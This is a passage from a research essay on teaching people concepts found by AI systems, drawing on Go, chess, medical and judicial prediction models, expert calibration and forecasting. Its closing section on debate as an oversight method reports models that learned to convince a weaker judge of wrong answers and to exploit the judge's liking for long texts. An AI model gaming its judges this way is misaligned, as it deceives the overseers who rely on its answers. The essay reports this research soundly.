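Players could study AlphaGo's games, but they could not use the program. Leela Zero, an open-source program, became available in October 2017, and analysis tools followed. A player could now enter her own game, see which moves the program considered, try a different move, and see how it changed her estimated chance of winning.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) used this delay as a natural experiment. Shin, Kim and Kim measured how much each of 1.3 million moves in Korean professional games between January 2014 and March 2020 lowered the player's probability of winning. The average loss was 3.5 percentage points. It barely changed after AlphaGo's match but fell clearly after the tools arrived.

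Players doing South Korea's compulsory military service when the programs appeared were a comparison group. They had no access to the programs for at least six months, and their moves did not improve significantly. The researchers compared the two groups' changes in the first 50 moves of their games. The 95% confidence intervals below are calculated from the researchers' standard errors.

| Period | Extra improvement with access, points per move | Interval |
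|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's games only, March 2016 to October 2017 | 0.08 | −0.18 to 0.34 |
| Analysis tools, from October 2017 | 0.28 | 0.09 to 0.46 |

Military service itself could have held players back, but a similar comparison from before AlphaGo found no significant effect. This makes the study the best evidence that access to the programs caused some of the improvement. But soldiers were also cut off from colleagues who were using the programs, so the players who improved may have learned partly from each other.

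Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learned from seeing the AI's "reasoning processes" and not from its actions alone. This is plausible, but the two intervals overlap a lot, so the comparison does not clearly show that the tools helped more than AlphaGo's games did. The tools also provide numbers and sample continuations rather than explanations in words, and they offer unlimited examples and immediate feedback on a player's own mistakes. Any of these features could have caused the improvement.

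The improvement came mostly in the first 50 moves, with no obvious change between moves 51 and 140. This is more consistent with players learning opening patterns than with a general improvement in their judgment, although the middle of the game may be too complex for people to improve quickly.

Using a Go program to grade people who train with Go programs is somewhat circular, but the grades have some relation to who wins. Winners lost an average of 3.43 points per move, slightly fewer than losers, who lost 3.88.

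*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a Go study by Choi and colleagues in which move quality rose by more than half a point within a year of a free program's release and levelled off at two points in under two years. Younger players seem to have improved considerably more than older ones.

### A change in style that began before AlphaGo

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied style rather than quality. They treat groups of stones and contested areas as points in a network. To see which points depend on each other, they add stones at random and record how KataGo's forecast of the final territory changes. Two points are strongly linked if their forecasts tend to change together. They define "tension" as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths. If three groups all affect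 one another with strength 1, tension is 2, but if only two are linked, it is 1. High tension means a single move can disturb several fights at once.

Professional Go games since 2016 have had more tension than those from 2000 to 2015, and the level is now close to that in Leela Zero's games. General improvement among players is unlikely to explain the increase, because tension falls as amateurs get stronger.

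But the rise began around 2008. Cerioli and colleagues connect it with early programs such as Crazy Stone, which seems doubtful. According to Bilalić and colleagues, Crazy Stone had an Elo rating of about 2000 when the best human players were close to 4000, so professionals had little to learn from it. Whatever started the trend may have continued after 2016, and a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole increase to AlphaGo. Still, the peak between 2016 and 2019 suggests that the stronger programs added something.

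Cerioli and colleagues also found that people's error rates rise through the late middlegame as fights accumulate, while the engines' rates seem to stay low. Players may therefore have learned from the programs to leave fights unresolved without learning to handle them as well as the programs do. Concept teaching could have a similar result if officials learned to favour an AI system's complicated plans but could not manage the complications.

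### Training with early chess computers

Older evidence comes from chess computers, which at first played no better than amateurs. Shops in Western Europe began selling them in 1977, but players in the Soviet Union had almost no access to them until 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) compared about 20,000 players from the two regions, using more than 500,000 tournament games from 1970 to 2000.

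Access to chess computers raised ratings by about 11 Elo points. Against a previously equal opponent, that increases a player's expected score from 50% to about 51.6%. The estimate averages over all players in a region, including those who never used a chess computer. If a quarter of players had trained with one and nobody else had benefited, those who trained would have gained about 44 points on average.

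Western players had no systematic advantage before 1977, gained one over the next 12 years, and lost it after 1989. The comparison covers only two regions, and a lot else changed in the Soviet Union around 1989. The result is more convincing because players improved more in tournaments with White than with Black, and they had usually practised with White. They did so because early chess computers always opened with the same move when playing White.

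Only players weaker than the best available computers benefited, and those with few local chess events benefited more, so the computers helped people who lacked good human opponents. The gap between stronger and weaker players narrowed.

However, players with access to chess computers were less successful at exploiting their opponents' blunders, probably because they had trained with computers, which don't make the mistakes a tired or distracted person makes. Similarly, an official who learns strategic concepts from a very capable AI system may be less prepared for the errors of the people she deals with.

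### No clear gain for elite chess players after AlphaZero

Bilalić and colleagues looked for similar gains among top chess players. They used the engine Stockfish to grade 11.6 million moves played between 1985 and 2021 by the world's top 20 players, the top 20 under age 20, and the top 20 over 65. The juniors improved suddenly around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet were spreading. The overall top 20 improved gradually, and their accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the strength of the best available engine. That isn't strong evidence of learning from engines, because any two things that rise over the same decades will correlate.

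The neural-network engines that followed AlphaZero did not visibly improve the play of the top 20 chess players. These players got worse in 2020 and 2021, possibly because of the pandemic or the spread of faster games. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, called AlphaZero his "hero" and began to sacrifice material more often for long-term advantages. He went unbeaten in 125 games between July 2018 and October 2020, but his moves were slightly less accurate than in the early 2010s.

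One likely reason for the difference from Go is that chess players could already learn from superhuman engines. Before AlphaZero, the best chess engines were rated around 3050 and the best people around 2850, and the new engines added fewer than 30 points. In Go, the programs went from far below the best professionals to far above them within a few years.

The measure could also have missed some learning. Bilalić and colleagues left out the first ten moves of every game because top players know them so well, but new opening ideas may appear there. Carlsen's sacrifices may have made positions harder for both players, which could have lowered his accuracy while improving his results. A concept can change how someone plays, and even help them win, without bringing their moves closer to an engine's.

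### Feedback that officials would not have

These records cover hundreds or thousands of people over many years of real competition, so they are better evidence of lasting gains than a test of four grandmasters on one set of puzzles. But the players had a great deal of help. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes superhuman programs as everywhere in serious study, where players use them as teachers and to review their games. A professional can test a new idea against a program hundreds of times before risking it in a tournament, then learn where she went wrong the same evening. Such quick and reliable feedback is important for developing expert intuition.

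The finance ministry's officials would get no such feedback on a banking reform. They could only study the AI system's recommendations and any accompanying explanations. The closest parallel in Go is the period between March 2016 and October 2017, when professionals could replay AlphaGo's games but could not query the program. Their moves hardly improved in those 19 months, even though they studied the game for a living.

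## Teaching people what scientific prediction models have found

Prediction models in medicine and social science learn from records of what happened to people, such as patients' diagnoses or defendants' court hearings. The records contain answers, so these fields are grounded domains. But concept teaching is harder to test there than in chess or Go, because the outcomes are noisy and the model's concept may be wrong.

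### Noisy answers and accidental patterns

Even a sound concept gives many wrong answers if the outcome also depends on things nobody recorded. Suppose a feature lets people pick the sicker of two patients 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Most of the grandmasters' rounds had 12 questions. On a test of that length, someone who had mastered the feature would still get half or fewer right about 28% of the time. Researchers would need roughly 130 questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that person from someone who was guessing.

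The concept may also reflect a chance pattern in the data. AlphaZero's wins showed that its ideas worked, but the only evidence for a prediction model's ideas is its records, and some of the differences between people in those records are due to luck. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) illustrates the problem with a simple model. Suppose every case has 20 yes-or-no features and only one of them affects the outcome. A case that ended well and a case that ended badly will differ on about ten features, so a person comparing them has about ten possible explanations, only one of them true. Comparing more cases eliminates false explanations, but a photograph contains far more than 20 features.

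Researchers therefore test patterns on new cases, preferably from a different source. Ng, Masarone and colleagues (2023), in *The benefits and pitfalls of machine learning for biomarker discovery*, warn that a pattern found in one group of patients may not hold in others. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, a model trained on 84,743 photographs of the back of the eye told men from women with 86.5% accuracy on images from the same source, but 78.6% on 252 photographs from an eye clinic. Much of the drop seems to come from diseased eyes, because the model's accuracy on the clinic's healthy eyes was 85.4%.

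### From a prediction to a lesson

Researchers who want to teach people what such a model has found usually follow five steps:

1. They train a model that predicts something experts cannot predict, or predicts it better.
2. They work out which feature the model uses and describe it in a way people can recognise.
3. They check on new data that the feature goes with the outcome.
4. They teach the feature to people.
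5. They test those people on held-out cases.

Many projects stop after the first step. Ludwig and Mullainathan mention a model that predicts patients' knee pain from X-rays better than clinicians do, but its developers could not identify the physical defects it had detected. *To Tell The Truth* (2023) describes a language model that detects deception in text about as well as people do, and does well in cases where people do poorly. The paper leaves open whether the model could help people detect deception themselves.

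Other work focuses on describing and checking the feature. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes how economists have studied games where a machine-learning model predicts players' choices correctly and economic theory does not, to see what the theory misses. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) automates this step with a system that proposes hypotheses from raw data and tests them statistically. A hypothesis that passes such a test might still not help anyone make better predictions.

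### Telling a patient's sex from the retina

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) carried out all five steps in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. Ophthalmologists examine photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, for signs of disease. They can't tell from these photographs whether the patient is a man or a woman, but neural networks can. Given one man's photograph and one woman's, the best network would correctly tell which was which about 97% of the time. Sex is a convenient test because patients' records already contain the right answers, though doctors don't need a photograph to learn it. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* has since used a network of this kind to study how a diabetic eye disease differs between men and women.

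Delavari and colleagues trained a network on 3,306 images, compared with 1.8 million for the best network. On new images from two sources, their network would rank 66% and 73% of such pairs correctly.

To find out what the network was using, the researchers made heat maps of the regions that influenced its answers, mainly the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They also had the network alter photographs until it classified them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick tubes resembling vessels and a more distinct optic disc. The researchers admit that interpreting such pictures is subjective, so they used them only to come up with hypotheses. They wrote down 14 that could be measured, for example that the vessels in men's eyes have more branches.

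They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs and retested nine on another 400. The table shows the difference between men and women, in standard deviations. A positive number means the difference was in the predicted direction.

| Feature | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Number of branching points and ends | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
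| Total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Size of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessel coverage, upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Vessel coverage, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
| Size of the vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | −0.02 | No |
| Vessel coverage, lower outer quarter | 0.51 | −0.05 | No |
| Darkness around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |

The average difference fell from 0.69 standard deviations to about 0.15. Such a drop is expected when features are chosen for doing best in a small sample, because some of them did well by luck. If the researchers had started teaching after the first 100 photographs, four of the nine features in the lesson would probably have been useless.

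The evidence for the other five is not very strong either. The published p-values match one-sided tests, which are defensible because each hypothesis predicted a direction. With two-sided tests, only three features would have passed. The 500 photographs also came from 367 patients, so some patients contributed photographs of both eyes, which are not fully independent evidence.

### Training the ophthalmologists

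Twenty-six ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images then took a test. In each of 100 pairs, they had to choose the man's eye, and nobody told them whether they were right. The training took about 15 minutes. Participants watched a short presentation on the features and then practised on 50 pairs with feedback. Finally, they took a second test without feedback. The percentages of correct answers were as follows:

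| | Before | During practice | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6 | 74.3 | 65.9 |
| People without experience | 52.0 | 80.2 | 66.2 |

Both groups improved from roughly chance level to about 66%. For the ophthalmologists, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 11 to 17 points, calculated from the published standard deviations as if the two tests were independent. This estimate is much more precise than the grandmaster study's.

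The ophthalmologists' years of experience gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with research on determining the sex of day-old chicks, which people thought took years to learn. Once researchers had identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it, novices quickly did as well as professionals. In tasks like these, the feature may be hard to find but easy to learn. That is encouraging for concept teaching, although looking for prominent vessels is surely easier than learning when a long-term sacrifice will work.

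It is less clear what the participants learned. No control group practised without the presentation, so the 50 practice pairs may have taught participants something even without it. Their score also suggests this, because they chose correctly in 66% of pairs when judging by eye. Based on the published averages and spreads, counting branching points exactly and using nothing else would give the correct choice in about 58% of pairs. Measuring all five confirmed features exactly would give about 65% if the features were unrelated, and probably less in fact, because three of them measure nearly the same thing.

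They may have noticed something during practice that the presentation didn't mention, or the differences may have been larger in the photographs they saw. The article doesn't say which photographs the tests used, or whether the second test repeated the pairs from the first. A comparison group given only the practice would resolve much of this uncertainty.

Delavari and colleagues also note that people ended up about as accurate as the network, which they consider consistent with people having picked up everything the network had learned. But people and the network could be equally accurate while getting different pairs right. The researchers could test their suggestion by checking whether both made mistakes on the same pairs.

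Networks trained on many more images do far better, so people have learned only a small part of what a retinal photograph reveals about sex. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still calls the features behind these predictions elusive, despite heat maps and measurements, and compares the problem to chess and Go programs that find excellent moves without showing why those moves are good.

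### Faces that predict a judge's decision

Ludwig and Mullainathan studied a noisier outcome, whether a judge has a defendant wait for trial in jail or at home. In the United States, the judge decides this within a day or two of the arrest and is legally supposed to consider the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. The researchers trained a neural network on 22,696 cases from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, to predict the judge's decision from the defendant's mug shot alone.

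On 9,604 other cases, the network could tell a jailed defendant from a released one in 62.5% of pairs. With the criminal record and other information added, this rose to 78%. By this measure, the face alone provided 45% of the improvement over guessing:

(62.5 − 50) / (78 − 50) = 0.45

The share was 27% by another common measure of accuracy. Judges jailed defendants in the top quarter of the network's face scores 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. The difference between defendants facing violent and non-violent charges was only 4.8 points.

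People could hardly see this pattern. Ludwig and Mullainathan showed participants 50 pairs of real mug shots, matched by gender, race and approximate age, and paid them for each jailed defendant they correctly identified. Although participants got feedback after every pair, they were right only 51.4% of the time on the last 40. This result makes it somewhat less likely that feedback alone explains the ophthalmologists' gain, although a judge's decision is harder to predict than a patient's sex.

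Heat maps didn't help the researchers find the feature. When they tried one on a network that estimates age, it highlighted almost the whole face. A heat map also can't show how a feature has to change to alter the prediction. So the researchers changed each face in a set of artificial mug shots in the direction that most raised or lowered the predicted chance of jail. Unrestricted changes soon produced images that no longer looked like faces, so they used a second network, trained to generate mug shots, to keep the images realistic. This gave them pairs of faces that were alike except for whatever affected the prediction.

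Other participants then guessed which face in each pair had the higher predicted chance of jail. Their accuracy started slightly above 50% and, with feedback, soon rose to nearly 70%. When asked to describe the difference, many said one face looked tidier or better groomed. The researchers then made new pairs that did not differ in grooming, and participants consistently described one face as heavier or rounder.

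Other people rated real mug shots for how well-groomed and how heavy-faced the defendants looked. Judges had jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the heaviest-faced quarter 7 points less often than the least heavy-faced quarter. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known that either feature was related to judges' decisions.

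Ludwig and Mullainathan had outsiders name the features because they worried that they might read their own ideas into the images, as people do with ink blots. Delavari and colleagues, by contrast, interpreted their network's images themselves. To guard against chance findings, Ludwig and Mullainathan also left 19,009 cases untouched until a journal had accepted their article. They then repeated their main analyses on those cases and found similar results.

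The 70% figure measures how well participants predicted the network's ratings of artificial faces, not judges' decisions about real people. The network ranks only 62.5% of real pairs correctly, so a person who learned every pattern it uses would probably do no better on them. A more informative test would be to tell people about grooming and heavy faces, then ask them again which of two real defendants a judge had jailed.

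Ludwig and Mullainathan also acknowledge that the procedure cannot produce concepts people do not yet understand, because people have to name what they see. People already knew what "well-groomed" meant and only had to learn that it predicts jail. That knowledge counts as a concept in the strict sense, but it is much easier to convey than AlphaZero's plans, which even the researchers couldn't fully describe.

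### Predicting judges and judging well

Suppose a trainee judge learns both features and gets better at predicting her colleagues' decisions. She has learned something true, but it won't make her a better judge, because the answers record what judges decided, not what they should have decided. If she tried to match those answers in her own courtroom, she would be more likely to jail people because they looked untidy.

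Judges could conceivably be right, in a narrow sense, to consider faces if these revealed the risk of another arrest. Ludwig and Mullainathan tested this with a rough calculation. A one-unit rise in the network's face score goes with a rise of 0.6963 in the rate at which judges jail people. A one-unit rise in predicted rearrest risk goes with a rise of 0.6103. If judges used faces only as a guide to risk, one unit of face score would have to correspond to

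0.6963 / 0.6103 = 1.14

units of rearrest risk. Among released defendants, the actual figure was 0.61. The face does carry some information about rearrest, but only about half as much as it would need to. The researchers tentatively conclude that judges' use of faces probably reflects error. By their own figures, though, risk could account for about half of the effect.

Rearrest is also an imperfect way to check the answers. It records what the police did, and an untidy appearance may influence them too. Worse, nobody knows whether the 23.3% of defendants in jail would have been rearrested if judges had released them. To bring the overall figure up to 1.14, the link between face score and rearrest would have to be 2.88 among jailed defendants, nearly five times as strong as among released ones. Ludwig and Mullainathan reasonably consider this implausible, but they can't check it.

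The network trained on mug shots learned only to match judges' decisions, so the same concept can be useful for one task and harmful for another. A defence lawyer could use it to anticipate a decision, and a court could use it to look for bias. A chess player has less reason to worry about this, because AlphaZero's training rewarded winning, which is also what the player wants.

### Features that predict without causing

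The retinal study shows that a taught feature can improve prediction without being a cause. People distinguished men's eyes from women's more accurately after learning about the vessels and the dark area around the optic disc, but treating the vessels would not change anyone's sex. Nobody would think the vessels determine sex, but it would be much easier to mistake a feature that predicts a disease for one of its causes.

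Suppose a network found that people with fewer branches in their retinal vessels have more heart attacks. A doctor who learned this could send the right patients for further tests. She might also prescribe a drug that makes vessels branch, which would help only if the lack of branches contributes to heart attacks. Both might instead result from years of high blood pressure. Statisticians express the difference like this:

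- predictive: P(heart attack | few branches), the risk among people who are found to have few branches
- causal: P(heart attack | do(few branches)), the risk if someone changed people's vessels so that they had few branches

The doctor can use the first probability to choose whom to test, but needs the second to choose a treatment. The review *Artificial intelligence-driven multiple sclerosis diagnosis using genomic and medical imaging data* warns that disease markers identified by prediction alone can be unreliable because of confounders, factors that influence both the marker and the outcome.

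Doctors have made this kind of mistake even with explanations that sounded causal. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* gives the example of drugs meant to prevent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, which instead increased deaths from irregular heartbeats. Surgeons also long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible when treating breast cancer, based on a theory about how the disease returns that clinical trials later showed to be false. Both ideas were plausible and easy to teach, so testing whether doctors understood them would not have revealed that they were wrong.

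Testing on more held-out cases doesn't help with this, because nobody changed the feature in those cases or in the training data. A feature that merely accompanies the outcome can therefore predict it as well as a cause would. The problem doesn't arise in chess, because making a move changes the position and an engine can work out what follows. For heart attacks or detention, researchers need an experiment in which they change the feature themselves.

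Ludwig and Mullainathan ran a small experiment of this kind. They asked people to imagine they were judges and decide whether to release defendants, using a criminal record and a mug shot. The researchers had randomly altered how well-groomed or heavy the faces looked. Participants were more likely to jail defendants who looked less groomed or less heavy-faced, so appearance did affect their decisions. But the participants were not real judges and their decisions were hypothetical. The researchers leave to later work whether appearance also affects decisions in real courtrooms.

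This is probably enough evidence for a defence lawyer to suggest that a client comb his hair, since the advice does almost no harm if it is wrong. An official who plans to change a banking system because of a pattern in past bank failures would need much better evidence that the pattern is causal.

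## How well performance on checkable questions has predicted performance on others

Most concept-teaching experiments tested people on questions much like the ones they had practised. Psychologists, risk analysts and AI researchers have longer records of whether success on one kind of question predicts success on another.

### Chess lessons and school mathematics

Schools in several countries teach chess partly in the hope of making children better at mathematics. In 2016, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 studies of such lessons, with 5,221 participants. Children who had learned chess scored an average of 0.34 standard deviations higher on other school subjects and mental abilities, enough to move an average pupil to about the 63rd percentile. Blanch (2022), a critical review, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.44 for this average and describes the effect as rather weak.

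Almost none of these studies had an active control group, in which children take up some other new activity with an equally keen instructor. Without one, the gain could come from the excitement of doing something new or from teachers' expectations. To test this, Sala and Gobet (2017) ran two experiments in Italian schools, reported in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* One compared chess with both draughts and ordinary lessons among 233 children, and the other used Go instead of draughts, among 52 children. The table shows average scores on a six-question mathematics test, adjusted for how well the children had done beforehand.

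| | Chess | Other game | Ordinary lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 233 children, 25 hours of chess or draughts | 1.64 | 1.75 | 1.83 |
| 52 children, 15 hours of chess or Go | 2.30 | 1.63 | 2.60 |

Chess had no significant benefit in either experiment. In the smaller one, the games replaced some mathematics and science lessons, which may be why the children who learned Go did worst. The experiments could have missed a small effect. In the larger one, the 95% interval for the difference between chess and ordinary lessons is about −0.6 to 0.2 points. This was calculated from the published figures by treating the children as independent, but they learned in classes, so the real uncertainty is greater.

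A much larger British trial also found no benefit. It randomly assigned classes to a year with or without chess lessons, and a year later the 1,965 children who had learned chess did no better in public examinations than the 1,900 who hadn't.

Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, also found that better experiments showed smaller benefits from chess, music and working-memory training, in which people practise holding information in mind. They conclude that far transfer, the transfer of learning between loosely related subjects, rarely occurs. Bigand and Tillmann (2022) dispute this conclusion for music, although they report that a meta-analysis of earlier meta-analyses found no far transfer.

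Sala and Gobet favour an old explanation by the psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth, that learning carries over from one task to another to the extent that the tasks share elements. Chess and arithmetic share a few, such as adding up the values of pieces, but most of what a chess player learns is about chess. Even within a field, expertise carries over only partly, whether between cardiology and neurology or between different chess openings. One study that Blanch cites found that chess lessons helped children solve mathematical problems, but only when the lessons included general rules for solving chess problems.

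These results make it unlikely that officials would get better at policy by learning AlphaZero's concepts. They don't show that the teaching process is untrustworthy, because the case for using it elsewhere never depended on chess skill carrying over. If pupils learn chess well from pairs of positions that differ in one important way but get no better at fractions, pairs of examples might still help teach them fractions.

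But a teaching method could also depend on elements that the two subjects share. Teaching with pairs of positions may work in chess because the teacher can be sure which difference between them matters. If she had to choose pairs of banking reforms, she might well emphasise the wrong difference.

### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Risk analysts often need answers that nobody can check in time, such as the chance that a volcano will erupt or an invasive fish will spread. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to decide how much weight each expert should get. Experts first answer calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn, and then answer the target questions. In *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, Cooke (2016) measures performance by statistical accuracy, which is whether true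 values fall inside an expert's ranges as often as they should, and by information, which is how narrow those ranges are.

For example, suppose the finance ministry asks two bankers how many deposits would leave small banks in the first week if the new insurance covered only large banks. It first asks them ten questions about past banking crises. For each question, each banker gives three numbers, setting them so that the true value should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below them. These numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. The table shows how many true values should fall into each interval and how many did.

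| | Below the 5% number | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Banker A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Banker B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Banker B is overconfident, because six of ten true values fell outside ranges that should have contained nine. To score this, let *s* be the observed share in each interval and *p* the expected share, and compute

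I = Σ s ln(s / p)

An empty interval adds zero. I is 0.075 for A and 0.75 for B, and multiplying by twice the number of questions gives 1.5 and 15.0. The statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least that large. Under a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, this probability is about 0.68 for A and 0.002 for B.

Suppose B's ranges are narrower, so that B scores 2 for information and A scores 1. Cooke's method weights each expert in proportion to accuracy times information. A still gets more than 99% of the total weight, because B's ranges were so often wrong. If A puts the chance of losing over a fifth of deposits at 30% and B puts it at 2%, a simple average gives 16%, while Cooke's method gives almost 30%.

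Overconfidence like B's is common. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 professional studies were statistically accurate. A ministry that chose its advisers by reputation would probably choose several overconfident ones.

### Tests of Cooke's method

Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in the same 33 studies. Performance weights did better on the calibration questions in 32 of them, but this test is too easy because the same questions had determined the weights. Testing on the target questions would be much better, but their answers seldom become known.

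Researchers therefore use cross-validation, calculating the weights from some calibration questions and scoring the combined judgment on the others. When they used 80% of the questions to calculate the weights, performance weighting still did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this one-sided would occur about once in a thousand times.

Which method is better depends on what the analyst wants, though. On the held-out questions, performance-weighted judgments were less statistically accurate than equally weighted ones but about twice as informative. They scored higher overall because the overall score multiplies the two measures. Someone who mainly wanted ranges that reliably contain the truth might prefer a simple average.

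Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, published the best-known criticism in 2008. He held out one calibration question at a time and found no clear advantage for performance weights. Cooke replied that this procedure is biased against performance weights. If an expert does terribly on one question, leaving it out raises that expert's weight in the combined judgment that is tested on that question. The objection is fair, but it also shows how much the weights can depend on a single question when there are only ten or so.

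Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) added 16 studies and tested whether differences between experts were just luck. They randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel. Performance varied much more within real panels than within shuffled ones, so experts who did well on some questions tended to do well on others. This gives some support to using performance on checkable questions as evidence of reliability.

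However, cross-validation uses only questions with known answers. It tests whether an expert's performance on some past banking crises predicts their performance on others. An analyst still has to judge whether the reform is similar enough to those crises, because no score can establish that. The method also requires the same expert to answer both sets of questions, so it would not work for the step from chess players to officials.

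### Forecasts over 25 years

Forecasting tournaments have produced much more data than panels of scientists and engineers. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* points out that the tournaments can involve thousands of people over several years. Most tournament questions resolve within months, which raises the question of whether good short-range forecasters are also good at long-range forecasts.

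There is little direct evidence, because answers to the other questions take a long time to arrive. Old predictions are a poor substitute. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that many were too vague to score, and that governments may no longer collect the data needed to check the precise ones.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, did have suitable forecasts from 1988 and 1997, when experts estimated the chances of certain events within 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers asked about things that change slowly, such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where borders run, to give the experts a reasonable chance of success.

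Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in borders. Accuracy fell faster with time on topics where expertise had given no advantage in the shorter forecasts, so short-range results gave some indication of which topics would stay predictable. The evidence is thin because it covers few topics and rare events, and because it compares groups, which doesn't show that the people who were best over five years were also best over 25. But the answers were unavailable when the forecasters made their judgments, which is unusual in this literature and very close to a ministry's situation.

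A good record on short-range forecasts also doesn't settle disagreements about the distant future. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, brought together specialists and "superforecasters", generalists known for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. The specialists were more worried about threats to humanity, especially from AI in the long run. After four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had changed the other's views much. The superforecasters' record apparently wasn't enough to persuade the specialists, and it is hard to say whether it should have been.

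### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman had spent decades studying errors in expert judgment, while Gary Klein had studied people such as firefighters, who often make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to settle when someone should trust an expert's intuition, and agreed on two conditions:

- The environment is regular enough that cues the expert can notice reliably go with certain outcomes.
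- The expert has had a long time to learn those regularities, with quick and clear feedback.

Chess players meet both conditions. Poker players can too, because the odds are stable even though any single hand is uncertain. People who forecast political events decades ahead usually meet neither. Kahneman and Klein also warn that experts can be skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, often without noticing where their skill ends, and that their confidence is a poor guide to which tasks they do well.

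These conditions are useful because a person can assess them without knowing the right answer to the question. The ministry's officials would not meet the second condition because they lack feedback. Their sense that the plan is sound therefore deserves little trust, and they would have to justify the plan with evidence that the idea is true.

### Debate on different kinds of task

Research on overseeing AI systems is the closest parallel to trusting a method on uncheckable questions because it worked on checkable ones, since researchers have tested the same method on several kinds of task. The most studied method is debate, in which AI systems argue about an answer and a person or a weaker model judges. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer.

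Early positive results for debate came from reading comprehension tasks. The debaters could see a story and the judge could not, so debate gave the judge missing information. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this success would carry over to other tasks. Language models served as debaters and judges on nine sets of questions, which covered subjects including mathematics, logic, science and images.

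Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. Compared with a judge answering alone, it clearly helped only when the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, and even then it did not clearly help the weakest judge. Judges did best when they could read the article themselves. On most other tasks, debate had little or no benefit and made some judges worse, so the reading results alone would have led people to expect too much from it.

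These models are now old, but newer experiments have also had mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems and visual logic puzzles to test a version of debate in which one model proposes an answer and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. The table shows how much debate improved the judge's score compared with consultancy, with equal weight given to recognising right and wrong answers.

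| Task | Debating model | Judge | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

The two small differences were not significant, and the first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge got simpler instructions. Debate helped on both subjects but not for every pair of models, so the subject alone did not predict whether it would help.

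Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. With only five pairs, this is a hypothesis rather than a rule. They recommend testing for both conditions before using debate on a new kind of task. That is sensible for programming, but measuring the critic's advantage requires an answer key. A ministry without one could only read the transcripts to see whether its judge checks claims. The researchers say they have not shown that debate helps in fuzzier domains.

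Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model on mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. They used the right answers only to measure the results, so this is a good example of a withheld-answer test. The model trained without a critic gradually learned to convince the judge of wrong answers. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7% and kept accuracy high for much longer.

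However, the researchers had to limit how much the critic could write, because in early trials without a limit it won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for long texts. The researchers also describe similar work by another team, in which debate training raised accuracy on mathematics but critics learned to fool the judge. If results differ this much within mathematics, the right settings for policy advice probably won't be obvious.

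### People judging a question that nobody debated

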